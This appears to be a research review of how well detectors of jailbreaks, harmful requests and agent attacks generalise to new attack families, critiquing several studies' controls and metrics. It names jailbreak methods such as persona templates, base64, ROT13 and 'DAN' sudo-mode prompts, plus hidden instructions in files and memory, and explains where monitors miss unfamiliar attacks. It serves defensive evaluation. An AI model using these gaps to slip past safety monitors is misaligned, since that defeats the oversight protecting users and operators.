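Fomin's results do not show what a probe learns from its training data. One direct test is to change one aspect of the prompts, such as their wording, and see whether the probe's verdicts change. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on probes for harmful requests and concluded that the probes learn patterns of wording instead of harmfulness. The evidence that wording matters is good, but several of the tests lack a control that would rule out other explanations.

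### From near-perfect to near-zero

The probes are support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin. They use the final-layer activations at a prompt's last token. The attacks are undisguised harmful requests. For the in-domain tests, each probe was trained on one harmful and one benign dataset, with 20% of the data held out for testing, and accuracy was above 98%.

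Wang and colleagues then trained probes on Alpaca, a set of benign instructions, together with either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three other datasets. The table gives the range across seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

| Attacks in training | In-domain accuracy | FPR on Dolly | TPR on HarmBench | TPR on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100.0% | 12.4–20.8% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
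| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 4.8–11.0% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

The paper summarises the falls in accuracy as 15 to 99 points, but they are 4 to 21 points on Dolly, a benign dataset, and 56 to 99 points on the two attack datasets. Probes on larger models did no better. When the training data included ForbiddenQuestions, the probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 missed every request in HarmBench.

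Six of the seven probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than of Dolly's harmless prompts. Even a weak detector of harm would not do that, so these probes had probably learned a cue that is more common in Dolly's prompts than in HarmBench's. The cue may be the question form, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that had learned to flag questions would classify most of AdvBench and HarmBench as benign.

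Training on a single attack dataset is also unusually narrow. Fomin's probe was trained on a much wider collection, and it did better on AdvBench and HarmBench even when both were left out of training.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was safe, the models themselves classified between 96.5% and 99.8% of AdvBench and HarmBench correctly, with almost no false alarms on Alpaca and Dolly. The probes had access to activations from the same models, so they failed because of what they had learned to detect in those activations.

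### Comparison with word counts

The first of the paper's three follow-up studies compares the probes with *naive Bayes* classifiers, which don't represent the meaning of a prompt. These classifiers estimate how much more often each word occurs in attacks than in benign prompts, then combine the evidence as if the words were independent. Wang and colleagues trained versions on single words, pairs and triples, and measured in-domain accuracies from 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%.

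A high in-domain score is therefore not evidence that a probe has learned more than vocabulary. Nor does it show that the probes use the same words as naive Bayes, because two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways. The comparison also used only in-domain data. Testing naive Bayes on Dolly, HarmBench and AdvBench would have shown whether the probes transfer better than word counts.

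A later test in the paper also suggests that the datasets are easy to tell apart. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, had in-domain accuracies of 94% to 98%. Their TPR on AdvBench was 23% to 33%, compared with 34% to 43% for probes on the last layer.

### Harmless text in a harmful form

The second study used GPT-4o to replace the dangerous words in each attack prompt with harmless ones while preserving the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The cleaned prompts count as benign, so low accuracy on them means a high FPR. The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of them across three models, four attack datasets and two benign training sets.

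The probes still respond when the harm is removed from a prompt, so they do not respond to harm alone. But the training data gave little basis for separating harm from phrasing, because all the prompts with this phrasing were attacks and the benign prompts came from a different dataset. Adding cleaned prompts to the training set as benign examples would test whether a probe can learn the difference.

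Some of the false alarms may also occur because a cleaned prompt closely resembles one particular attack in the probe's training data. MaliciousInstruct has 100 prompts, so a 20% test split would contain 20, and accuracy on it would be a multiple of 5%. The accuracies on the cleaned version include 11% and 37%, so the cleaned set probably contains rewrites of training prompts. GPT-4o was also instructed to choose replacements that look or sound like the original word, such as "book" for "bomb".

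Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts, which kept the harmless content but changed the phrasing. The table shows the results for probes trained with Alpaca.

| Model | Attack dataset | Accuracy on original data | FPR on cleaned prompts | FPR after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
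| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

Most of the false alarms disappeared although the content stayed the same, so the content can't have caused them. This is the paper's best evidence that the verdicts depend on phrasing. Other types of classifier had the same weakness. On Gemma-3-4B, logistic regression and a small neural network also classified only about 23% to 30% of cleaned prompts correctly.

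A useful control would paraphrase the original harmful prompts in the same way. If the probes rely on phrasing alone, they should miss the paraphrased prompts. If they still flag them, harm also contributes to the score. Without this control, it is unclear how much of the recovery comes from removing attack-like phrasing and how much from a general tendency to classify unfamiliar text as benign. The near-zero TPRs on HarmBench suggest that some of these probes have this tendency.

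### Trigger words

The third study also tests for *trigger words*, words that occur mainly in attacks. XSTest contains safe prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process", and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of its safe prompts. If XSTest's prompts are phrased like the training attacks, phrasing alone could still explain every error. Many of the prompts are how-to questions, so a fair comparison would need similar questions without the alarming words.

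Later results are more mixed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes with keyword matching. The probes were clearly better on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, so they must detect something besides individual words. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one dataset also failed to carry over to another. Wang and colleagues report accuracy but not AUROC, so part of the collapse they measured could come from a threshold that didn't carry over, rather than from probes ranking prompts less accurately.

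One way to improve a probe is to change what the model is doing when the probe reads its activations. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) added an instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify that message, and placed the probe at the end of the instruction. Under LODO on nine datasets with attacks, an instruction with the labels "malicious" and "benign" raised average AUROC by 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well, with gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points.

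David and Fomin take this as an answer to the trigger-word criticism, because the gain doesn't require attack vocabulary in the instruction. But the control removes trigger words only from the appended instruction, so the probe can still rely on those in the users' prompts. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

### Predicting success across 35 attack methods

The attacks in *False Sense of Security* are undisguised, so its results are weak evidence about new jailbreak methods. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, put each of 300 harmful requests into 36 forms: the plain request and 35 attack methods such as personas, base64 and leetspeak. They gave the 10,800 prompts to five open models, and an automatic grader from HarmBench judged whether each response carried out the request. They then trained probes to predict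 that judgement from activations at the prompt's last token, averaged over the model's layers.

These probes predict whether an attack will succeed, which is a different task from detecting an attempt. Every prompt in the collection asks for something harmful, so a detector of attempts should flag nearly all of them, including the base64 prompts, which were among the least successful against both Llama models. Success also depends on the target model. AIM, an attack that gives the model an unscrupulous persona, worked more than 90% of the time on Ministral-8B, but no method exceeded 14% on Llama-3.2-3B. The collection also has no benign requests, so it can't be used to measure a detector's false positive rate.

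For the in-domain test, Kirch and colleagues balanced successful and unsuccessful attacks and split them at random, so every attack method appeared in both the training and test sets. For the test on new methods, they took the ten most successful methods and held out one at a time. The table gives the range of results across a linear probe, a small neural network and a small transformer.

| Model | In-domain accuracy | Mean accuracy, method left out | Highest success rate of any method |
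|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 70–77% | 47–61% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86–88% | 55–62% | 40% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81–83% | 55–64% | 14% |
| Ministral-8B | 87–89% | 74–79% | over 90% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79–81% | 41–51% | over 60% |

The means cover eleven groups of prompts, one more than the ten attacks, so they are not exact averages over the attacks. Results varied widely between groups. All three Ministral probes had an accuracy above 80% on five of the eleven groups, while two of the three Qwen probes did not reach 80% on any. The more complex probes did not consistently outperform the linear one.

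The paper interprets the poor transfer as a sign that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. A probe can also score well in-domain by recognising the jailbreak method. If one persona often works and base64 almost never does, identifying the template predicts success fairly well, but only for templates in the training data.

The probes' accuracies also look poor against a simple baseline. Each left-out attack supplies 300 test prompts, apparently all the prompts made with that method, so the test data are not balanced between successful and failed attacks. On Llama-3.2-3B, no method succeeded more than 14% of the time, so a rule that always predicts failure would be right on at least 86% of the prompts for every method. The probes averaged 55% to 64%. They had probably trained on data in which half of the attacks succeeded, which would lead them to predict success too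 often on an attack that rarely works.

Some of the loss may therefore come from a shift in success rates rather than from different mechanisms. Ministral's better results could partly reflect the same effect, since attacks succeeded against it much more often. An AUROC for each left-out attack would distinguish the two explanations, because it doesn't depend on the success rate.

When Kirch and colleagues changed the models' activations until the neural-network probe predicted success, average compliance with 100 plain harmful requests rose from 21% to 41%. Changing them in the opposite direction reduced it to 4.8%. A probe can evidently find features that influence compliance even if it can't predict whether an unfamiliar attack will succeed.

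### New goals and new framings

A jailbreak prompt has a *goal*, the harmful thing it asks for, and a *framing*, the way it presents the request. For example, an attacker who wants to cheat in an online exam might ask for a film scene in which a character explains how. A test can leave goals, framings or both out of the training data, and this choice greatly affects how hard the test is.

A new request in a familiar attack template is generally easier to detect than a familiar request in a new template. In the collection of Kirch and colleagues, each attack method appears with 300 requests. Leaving one request out of training leaves 299 examples of each method, so a detector can recognise the template however unfamiliar the request. Leaving out a method removes every example of its template. The detector has still seen the same requests in other forms, but this may not help, because the new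 template can hide the request. For example, having seen a request in plain English doesn't help a detector recognise it in ROT13 if the detector can't decode ROT13.

This advantage depends on the benign data, because a detector can use framing as evidence of an attack only if harmless prompts are framed differently. If novelists and screenwriters use the same framings for innocent purposes, the detector has to judge the goal of the prompt, and new goals may then also be difficult.

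FrameShield, a detector that Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) present in *Hiding in Plain Text*, relies on framing by design. Its developers used GPT-4.1 to rewrite prompts so that many goals shared a framing and many framings shared a goal. A small network learned from pairs of these prompts to split a language model's activations into a goal vector and a framing vector. FrameShield ignores the goal vector and measures how far the framing vector departs from those of about 1,200 benign prompts. In detail, the anomaly score is

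$$s(x)=\lVert z_f(x)-PP^{\top}z_f(x)\rVert_2^2$$

where $z_f(x)$ is the framing vector, centred and rescaled to have unit variance in every direction over the benign prompts, and $PP^{\top}$ keeps only the directions that account for 80% of the original benign variation. The score is thus the squared length of whatever lies outside the usual variation. FrameShield flags a prompt if its score is above the 95th percentile, which should give an FPR of about 5% on similar benign text.

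Farzam and colleagues tested it on new goals by dividing the prompts by category, such as fraud or misinformation, and building the benign reference from only some of the categories. They describe the resulting gap as relatively small in most cases. That is true on average for the version that uses the final layer, whose mean accuracy across eight language models fell from 72.9% to 72.3%, but the change for individual models ranged from a gain of 11 points to a loss of 12.

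A second version selects the layer that best separates 250 harmful and benign calibration prompts. Its mean accuracy fell from 81.4% to 73.8%, and its accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 94% to 65%. Choosing the layer by its performance on known prompts may have made this version more dependent on those prompts' goals.

The test is also less strict than its name suggests. Farzam and colleagues describe rebuilding the benign reference without the new categories but do not mention retraining the network that extracts the framing, so this network may have seen the supposedly new goals. The baseline accuracies are also identical to those for the whole benchmark. The two sets of prompts could contain different shares of attacks, which would affect accuracy even if the detector's TPR and FPR stayed the same.

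A stricter comparison would train one detector on combinations of goals and framings, leaving out a goal, then a framing, then both. The last case matters because an attacker with a new method may also use it on new requests.

### Twelve transfers between datasets

Testing a detector on a different dataset usually changes the goals, framings and benign prompts all at once. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, trained detectors on each of four datasets and tested them on the other three. The detectors use a sentence encoder, a small model that turns a text into a vector, instead of a large language model's activations. Qiu and Li first fine-tuned the encoder to place harmful texts near one another and away from benign ones. The simplest detector is a logistic regression on the resulting vectors, with a threshold chosen on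 validation data from the training dataset.

The table shows its TPR and FPR, with in-domain results on the diagonal. The FPRs for the detector trained on WildJailbreak and tested on WildGuardMix or TomGibbs are calculated from the reported accuracies, miss rates and class proportions.

| Trained on | WildGuardMix (TPR / FPR) | WildJailbreak (TPR / FPR) | BeaverTailsQA (TPR / FPR) | TomGibbs (TPR / FPR) |
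|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 93.9% / 5.0% | 88.9% / 3.7% | 79.6% / 45.8% | 88.6% / 41.5% |
| WildJailbreak | 93.5% / 12.7% | 95.5% / 4.4% | 62.8% / 47.3% | 84.7% / 47.6% |
| BeaverTailsQA | 71.8% / 22.9% | 56.0% / 18.3% | 81.4% / 16.8% | 95.3% / 82.9% |
| TomGibbs | 91.9% / 81.9% | 89.2% / 72.0% | 97.1% / 91.1% | 98.8% / 10.7% |

The mean false positive rate over the 12 transfers was 47.3%, compared with 9.2% in-domain. Unlike the probes of Wang and colleagues, which mostly missed attacks on new data, this classifier mostly raised false alarms. After training on TomGibbs, it caught 97.1% of the harmful examples in BeaverTailsQA but also flagged 91.1% of the benign ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

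Only the two transfers between WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak held up well, and Qiu and Li note that these datasets share prompt texts. Over the other ten transfers, the mean FPR is about 55%, the mean accuracy 66% and the mean AUROC 0.72. The in-domain AUROC was at least 0.89 on every dataset, so the classifier also ranked examples much less well after transfer, and a different threshold would help only in part.

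Some of this loss comes from differences in the task. BeaverTailsQA labels each question together with its answer, so the same question can be harmful in one example and benign in another. A detector trained only on prompts has not been trained to judge answers. TomGibbs contains attacks hidden with word-substitution ciphers, and some of its benign examples are designed to combine harmful vocabulary with innocent goals.

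Qiu and Li's own method replaces the logistic regression with *prototypes*, the centres of clusters of harmful and benign training examples. It assigns a new text to the class of the nearest prototype. This lowered the mean FPR to 32.6%, but the mean TPR also fell, from 83.3% to 74.0%. Mean AUROC barely rose, from 0.764 to 0.769. The prototypes therefore seem to have reduced alarms more than they improved the detector's ability to tell unfamiliar attacks from unfamiliar benign text.

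## Studies that leave out one attack family at a time

Leaving out one attack family changes less than moving a detector to another dataset, so it should give cleaner evidence about new attacks. Yet the results range from a loss of 0.30 in AUROC to a single missed attack in about 4,000. Much of this range depends on how closely the left-out family resembles those still in training. The results also depend on whether the benign test examples come from the same setting as the attacks, and whether all the families share a template or a generator.

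### The same detectors in both kinds of fold

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 sessions of Claude Haiku 4.5 working as an AI agent in isolated containers. Some sessions contained an attack, which could be a tampered tool, a harmful request from the user, or an instruction hidden in a file, a web page or the agent's stored memory.

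Each detector scores a whole session using application evidence, kernel evidence or both. *Application evidence* consists of the user's prompt, the descriptions of the available tools and the agent's transcript. *Kernel evidence* is a log of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start a process or use the network. A tampered tool that copies a password into a log file may leave nothing in the transcript, but the copying appears in the system calls.

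A session counts as an attack only if the attack's intended effect appears in the evidence, which happened in 1,358 sessions. If the agent loaded a tampered tool but never used it, the session counts as a negative.

King and colleagues grouped the attacks into seven families, including command injection, credential theft and resource exhaustion. They scored ten detectors with five stratified folds, and again with seven folds that each left one family out of training. When they left out a family, they also moved the benign sessions from the same *hosts* (the tool servers and built-in tools that the left-out attacks used) out of the training set and into the test set. The table gives the mean AUROC over the folds for eight of the detectors.

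| Detector | Application, five folds | Application, family left out | Kernel, five folds | Kernel, family left out | Both, five folds | Both, family left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.872 | 0.689 | 0.905 | 0.733 | 0.975 | 0.840 |
| XGBoost | 0.922 | 0.703 | 0.931 | 0.750 | 0.988 | 0.850 |
| Qwen3-235B, judge | 0.713 | 0.705 | 0.783 | 0.775 | 0.847 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-80B, judge | 0.676 | 0.678 | 0.781 | 0.725 | 0.835 | 0.810 |
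| Qwen3-32B, judge | 0.724 | 0.672 | 0.755 | 0.741 | 0.831 | 0.723 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.916 | 0.713 | 0.976 | 0.901 | 0.992 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.919 | 0.722 | 0.967 | 0.882 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.925 | 0.688 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.984 | 0.791 |

AdaBoost and XGBoost combine many small decision trees and use 86 numerical features, such as the number of files a session opened. The judges are unmodified language models with 14 labelled example sessions in their prompts. The other two detectors, TabPFN and TabICL, are pretrained models for tables of numbers. On application evidence, TabPFN fell from 0.933 to 0.633 and TabICL from 0.932 to 0.636, the largest losses in the study. On kernel evidence, TabPFN fell from 0.952 to 0.777 and TabICL from 0.947 to 0.764. With both kinds, TabPFN reached 0.874 and TabICL 0.801 on left-out families.

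The seven detectors that learned from the training sessions (all but the judges) lost an average of 0.23 on application evidence and 0.13 on kernel evidence. King and colleagues conclude that detectors generalise to unseen attack families. That is fair if they mean that detectors do much better than chance, since the best version of each detector type stayed above 0.80. But XGBoost with both kinds of evidence ranked a random negative above a random attack 1.2% of the time in five-fold cross-validation and 15% of the time when the attack family was new. The study gives TPRs at fixed FPRs only for detectors trained on every family, so it is hard to say how many attacks from a new family XGBoost would catch at a usable threshold.

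The five-fold scores were also a poor guide to choosing a detector. TabPFN had the highest five-fold AUROC of all ten detectors on application evidence and the lowest on left-out families. The left-out figures have standard errors of 0.07 to 0.11, so their exact order is uncertain, but TabPFN's five-fold lead of more than 0.2 over the three judges disappeared on left-out families.

### Why the judges lost so little

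The two larger judges' results hardly changed when a family was left out. One reason is that King and colleagues removed that family's example sessions from the prompt but kept the prompt's descriptions of common kinds of attack, including silent data theft, resource overload and log poisoning.

The same judges' scores fell much more with a plain prompt that had examples but no descriptions. On both kinds of evidence together, Qwen3-235B fell from 0.838 to 0.695 and Qwen3-80B from 0.770 to 0.647. The descriptions therefore seem to have supplied much of the information that training examples would otherwise provide. A defender can write such descriptions, so this is a legitimate way to improve a detector, but it means that the judges had some information about every family in the test. King and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the result as generalisation to families absent from the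 examples.

They also compared two sets of examples on the same test sessions, which is a cleaner comparison than five folds against seven. One set covered all the families, and the other omitted the family under test. With that family omitted, AUROC fell from 0.842 to 0.832 for Qwen3-235B, from 0.841 to 0.812 for Qwen3-80B, and from 0.811 to 0.725 for Qwen3-32B. The two sets also used different sessions for the other families, so the omission may not explain the whole difference. But the smallest judge seems to depend most on having seen an example of the family under test.

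### New families and hard families

An average over seven attack families can hide large differences between them. King and colleagues give separate results for a BERT text classifier that read a summary of the kernel evidence. Its mean AUROC was 0.836, but it scored 0.606 when they left out the prompt-injection family and 0.997 when they left out the persistence family, which has only 35 attacks. The standard deviation between families was 0.135, so the standard error of the mean is about 0.05 if the seven are a sample of the families a detector might meet.

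Prompt injection attacks mostly change text, so they leave few signs among the system calls. This, rather than novelty, may be the main reason for the poor result on the family. Even in ordinary folds, where the same attacks appeared in training, the ten main detectors averaged only 0.70 to 0.76 on the family's three kinds of attack when they used kernel evidence.

### Related types that remain in training

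Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, divided jailbreaks by rhetorical strategy. Their best detector, a fine-tuned BERT model, had a mean AUROC of 0.997 and a mean TPR of 98.3% over 30 random splits. They then left out each of five types in turn. AUROC was at least 0.99 each time, and the TPRs were as follows.

| Type left out | Broader group | Labelled prompts | TPR |
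|---|---|---|---|
| Character role-play | Pretending | 112 | 96% |
| Superior model | Privilege escalation | 38 | 100% |
| Sudo mode | Privilege escalation | 22 | 100% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | Privilege escalation | 34 | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | Ethical appeal | 10 | 92% |

In the three privilege-escalation types, the prompt tells the model that it is a more powerful system or has entered an unrestricted mode. When one of these types was left out, the other two stayed in the training data. An ethical appeal gives the model a moral argument for breaking its rules, and no other attack type in the collection closely resembles it. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the more distinct a strategy is, the less likely a detector is to catch it.

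This is plausible, and it agrees with Fomin's finding that harmful requests became much harder to detect when the whole category was left out. But the evidence here comes mostly from one type. Role-play had the same TPR as simulated jailbreaking, even though simulated jailbreaking had two closely related types in training. The random splits also have no separate TPR for ethical appeals, so ethical appeals may have been harder to detect there too.

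The left-out types were probably less new than the design suggests. Hawkins and colleagues had type labels for only a small part of their 1,483 jailbreaks, so they labelled the rest with trained classifiers, which were just over 80% accurate. Some ethical appeals must have stayed in the training data under another label, and some test prompts labelled as ethical appeals were probably something else. A prompt could also belong to several types at once.

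Jailbreaks of different types can also share wording. The most common keywords in the jailbreaks included "openai", "jailbreak" and "dan", the name of a popular jailbreak persona ("do anything now"). A detector that learned the word "dan" from role-play prompts could use it to catch a superior-model prompt without recognising the strategy. Word-frequency classifiers had an AUROC of up to 0.987 in the random splits, but only BERT was tested on left-out types. Testing the word-frequency classifiers on those types too would show how much of BERT's 92% to 100% comes from shared vocabulary.

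Near-copies may have raised the random-split score too. Hawkins and colleagues made altered versions of prompts by translating them into Spanish and back and then substituting synonyms. Every non-zero count in their list of labelled types is even, as it would be if each prompt had one altered copy. If they made the copies before splitting the data, many test prompts had a near-copy in the training set. Leaving out a whole type avoids this problem as long as a prompt and its copy have the same label.

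### Four families that look alike to the detector

AdvGuard had a mean TPR of 99.98% on left-out families of system-prompt extraction. What it measures helps explain why this rate is so high.

AdvGuard compares each query in a session with the earlier ones and links it to the most similar one if the similarity exceeds a threshold. An attacker who sends many variants of one request therefore builds a large group of linked queries, while a user who asks unrelated questions does not. A statistical filter picks out groups with unusually high total similarity, and a small neural network then classifies each group from the strength and pattern of its links.

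This network never receives the words of the queries, so it loses no wording it could have used when PLeak, an attack that searches for effective extraction prompts, is left out of the training data. It needs only the pattern of repetition, and the other three attacks produce much the same pattern by rewriting, mutating or searching for prompts. For this detector, the four families are therefore similar, even if they look different to a human reader.

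That is a strength against attacks that rely on repetition. A harder test would use an attack that succeeds with a few dissimilar queries. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* notes that direct attacks can work in a single turn. AdvGuard's network examines a group of queries only once the group reaches 30. Until then, the detector relies on a classifier of individual prompts, which caught only 69% of attacks when its developers tested it alone on conversational data.

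The benign prompts in the left-out test probably made it easier as well. The paper's usual benign prompts, such as maths problems, film reviews and general questions, are unlikely to form long chains of similar queries. Real conversations do, because people rephrase questions and revise drafts. When all four attacks were mixed into conversations from the WildChat dataset, AdvGuard's TPR was 98.0% and its FPR was 3.4%. In another test, which mixed attacks into single-turn benign prompts, the TPR fell as low as 91.1%. AdvGuard did better on supposedly new attacks than in some of the paper's ordinary tests, so the left-out test must have been easier in other ways.

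Each fold had about 1,000 attack sessions and 1,000 benign ones. The 99.98% means one missed session in about 4,000. With no false alarms in 1,000 independent benign sessions, the true FPR could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. A service with a million benign sessions a day might then have up to 3,000 false alarms daily, even if its traffic matched the test data exactly.

### Markers that cross family boundaries

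A left-out family can also resemble the training families because the same people built them all. In the study by King and colleagues, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B had the highest AUROC on left-out families, 0.922, using kernel evidence. Its input included the network addresses a session contacted and the names of the session's temporary files. When King and colleagues replaced most of these with placeholders in both the training and test data, AUROC fell to 0.759 (95% interval 0.686 to 0.836).

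For safety, the attacks in this collection use fake credentials at fixed locations and network addresses reserved for documentation. A detector could learn such an address or file name from credential-theft attacks and then recognise it in a different family. Leaving out one family does not prevent this, because the other families contain the same names and addresses. XGBoost, which receives only counts and no names or addresses, had an AUROC of 0.750 on the same evidence. Almost all of Llama's advantage over XGBoost therefore depended on the names and addresses.

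The identifiers may also include real signals. King and colleagues point out that replacing them removes information about where data went, which a defender would want to use. The reserved addresses can't explain much of the loss by themselves, because only 2.7% of the malicious sessions triggered a rule for connections to them. File names may matter more. One could find out by regenerating the left-out family with new names and addresses and testing the original detector on it.

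Leaving out one dataset at a time has the same weakness when several datasets come from one project. Three of the 16 benchmarks that Goehausen and Sousa used, with 3,000 of the 12,111 prompts, come from one project, GenTel-Safe. When one of the three is left out, the detector still trains on the other two and can learn any habits of wording that all three share. Leaving out all three together would be a stricter test.

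### Benign examples from the same setting

The matched hosts in the study by King and colleagues remove an easy shortcut. If the left-out attacks all used one email server and the benign test sessions used other tools, a detector could score well by treating anything unusual about the email server as a sign of an attack. If the test also included benign sessions from that server, the detector would flag those too, which would lower its AUROC.

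Matching also makes the drop in AUROC harder to interpret. In the seven-fold design, each test fold contains both new attacks and unfamiliar benign sessions, and either could lower the AUROC. A third set of folds that left out the benign hosts but kept the attack family in training would separate the two effects.

It is unclear whether attacks from other families on those hosts stayed in the training data. If they did, the training data would include those hosts only in malicious or unused-attack sessions, and a detector might learn to treat the host itself as a sign of an attack. Scores on the left-out family would then be somewhat too low.

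Even well-matched benign examples can't reveal a problem that affects the whole collection. King and colleagues trained detectors on their main collection and tested them on 592 sessions with the same attack families but a different agent, Devstral 2 in a simple program of their own. XGBoost with both kinds of evidence had an AUROC of 0.842, and Llama with kernel evidence had 0.849. TabPFN with both kinds had only 0.662, compared with 0.874 on new attack families with the original agent.

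King and colleagues traced TabPFN's failure to one feature, the number of temporary files. The original agent always creates some, so the count was above zero in every session of the main collection, but it was zero in 57% of the new agent's sessions. Leaving out one attack family at a time could not have revealed this problem, because the same agent produced every training and test session.

### Grouped folds and a control that cannot fail

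Goehausen and Sousa's headline result, an F1 of 97.4% and a TPR of 95.4% at an FPR of 1.0%, comes from ordinary row-wise folds. They also ran grouped folds, but in their May 2026 report they don't report $\Delta F_1$, the difference between the row-wise and grouped F1 scores, so readers can't tell how much near-duplicates contributed to the 97.4%.

Every prompt in this evaluation was short enough not to be split, so two prompts could be grouped only if their text closely matched. Goehausen and Sousa point out that this kind of grouping misses heavily paraphrased, translated or encoded versions of the same prompt.

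They also report a random-label control meant to detect leakage. They shuffled the correct labels, compared them with the detector's existing predictions and found an AUROC of 0.515, close to chance. They conclude that the predictions don't rely on leaked information about individual rows.

The control can't support that conclusion. Randomly shuffled labels are unrelated to any fixed set of predictions, so the result will be close to chance whether or not the detector has memorised the test prompts. The control's F1 of 84.4% is also exactly what flagging every prompt would give. Given the detector's published error rates, shuffling the labels against its actual predictions should give an F1 of about 73%, so the calculation apparently didn't use those predictions.

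Goehausen and Sousa mention a stronger version that retrains the detector on shuffled labels. If the detector still predicted the shuffled labels of the test fold, the pipeline would have to be passing test labels into training. This check would help find programming errors, but not near-duplicates or dataset shortcuts, because shuffling also breaks their link to the labels.

In another diagnostic, they train a classifier to tell training prompts from test prompts, and they want its AUROC to be near 0.5. Shuffled folds will nearly always pass, since shuffling makes the two sets alike. It would be more informative to train the classifier to tell a left-out attack family from the other attacks. If it could barely do so, the family would not be new in any useful sense. A high AUROC would be weaker evidence that the family is new in that sense, because classifiers can often separate attack families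 that a detector handles equally well.

### Interpreting a near-perfect score

A score near 100% on a left-out family is good evidence that the detector can recognize the family without training on its template. A feature the family shares with the training attacks is enough to separate it from the benign test examples. Whether that feature is a real sign of an attack depends on the rest of the study's design, and running a simple baseline on the same split can help to find out.

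AdvGuard's developers measured how well the detector did on conversational data without its neural network, using only the prompt classifier and the filter on total similarity. It still caught all the attacks, with false positive rates of 0%, 3.5% and 6.7% on three datasets. The network reduced false alarms, but a single number, total similarity, was enough to find the attacks. When such a simple rule works, a high score on left-out families shows that the families share an obvious property. The detector can be expected to catch other attacks with that property, but the score gives no reason to expect it to catch attacks without it.

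The small number of families also limits the conclusion. Even if AdvGuard's four families were a random sample of extraction methods, four successes out of four would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure on about half of all methods. A detector that handles only 47% of methods would pass four tests in a row about one time in 20. The families are not a random sample, because AdvGuard's developers chose published attacks that suited their threat model.

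### When ordinary folds are the right choice

Ordinary folds are the better design when future traffic will resemble the training data. A company that retrains its detector every week on newly labelled traffic may mostly face kinds of attack it saw the week before. Removing a common family from training would then simulate a situation that rarely arises, and the score would underestimate the detector's performance.

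Ordinary folds are also useful for comparing kinds of attack. King and colleagues used five stratified folds to find which evidence works best for each of 12 attack mechanics. For silent copying of data through log files, the mean AUROC was 0.586 on application evidence and 0.976 on kernel evidence. The order reversed for injected references in retrieved documents, with 0.906 on application evidence and 0.703 on kernel evidence. In the seven-fold design, each mechanic is absent from training in only one fold, and one mechanic has only 11 attacks. Ordinary folds make the comparison fairer because they test every mechanic five times under the same conditions.

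With ordinary folds, choosing settings for a detector of known attacks takes little compute, and every family stays available for training. King and colleagues used one ordinary fold to choose among 16 versions of a neural network, and they infer that the choice hardly mattered because all 16 had AUROCs within 0.011 of one another. The chosen version had a mean AUROC of 0.897 in ordinary folds and 0.664 on left-out families. The 16 versions could have differed considerably on new families even though they scored similarly on the fold used to choose between them.

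A developer who cares about new attacks should therefore leave out families during model selection too. With seven families, the developer would set aside one for the final test, then choose the settings by leaving out each of the other six in turn. This takes more computation, and each detector trains on fewer families. For their fine-tuned language models, King and colleagues used a compromise that takes less computation, deciding when to stop training by testing on whole groups of tool servers absent from the training data.

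Ordinary folds can also quickly show that a detector is poor. Falco, a widely used security tool, applies fixed rules to system calls, and its default rules flagged every session in the collection, benign or malicious. Ranking sessions by the number of rules they triggered gave an AUROC of 0.565 in ordinary folds and 0.572 in the folds that left out attack families. The ordinary-fold score alone was enough to show that these rules would be of little use here.

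## Twelve jailbreak families at a fixed false-alarm rate

Studies that hold out attack families mostly report AUROC, which does not measure how many new attacks a detector would catch at an acceptable false positive rate. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured this detection rate on twelve jailbreak families for four detectors that use a language model's internal signals. Most detectors ranked the attacks well above benign prompts, but at a threshold meant to flag 1% of benign prompts, none caught more than 42% of attacks on average. Thresholds chosen on tidy benign data also produced far more false alarms than intended on prompts from real users.

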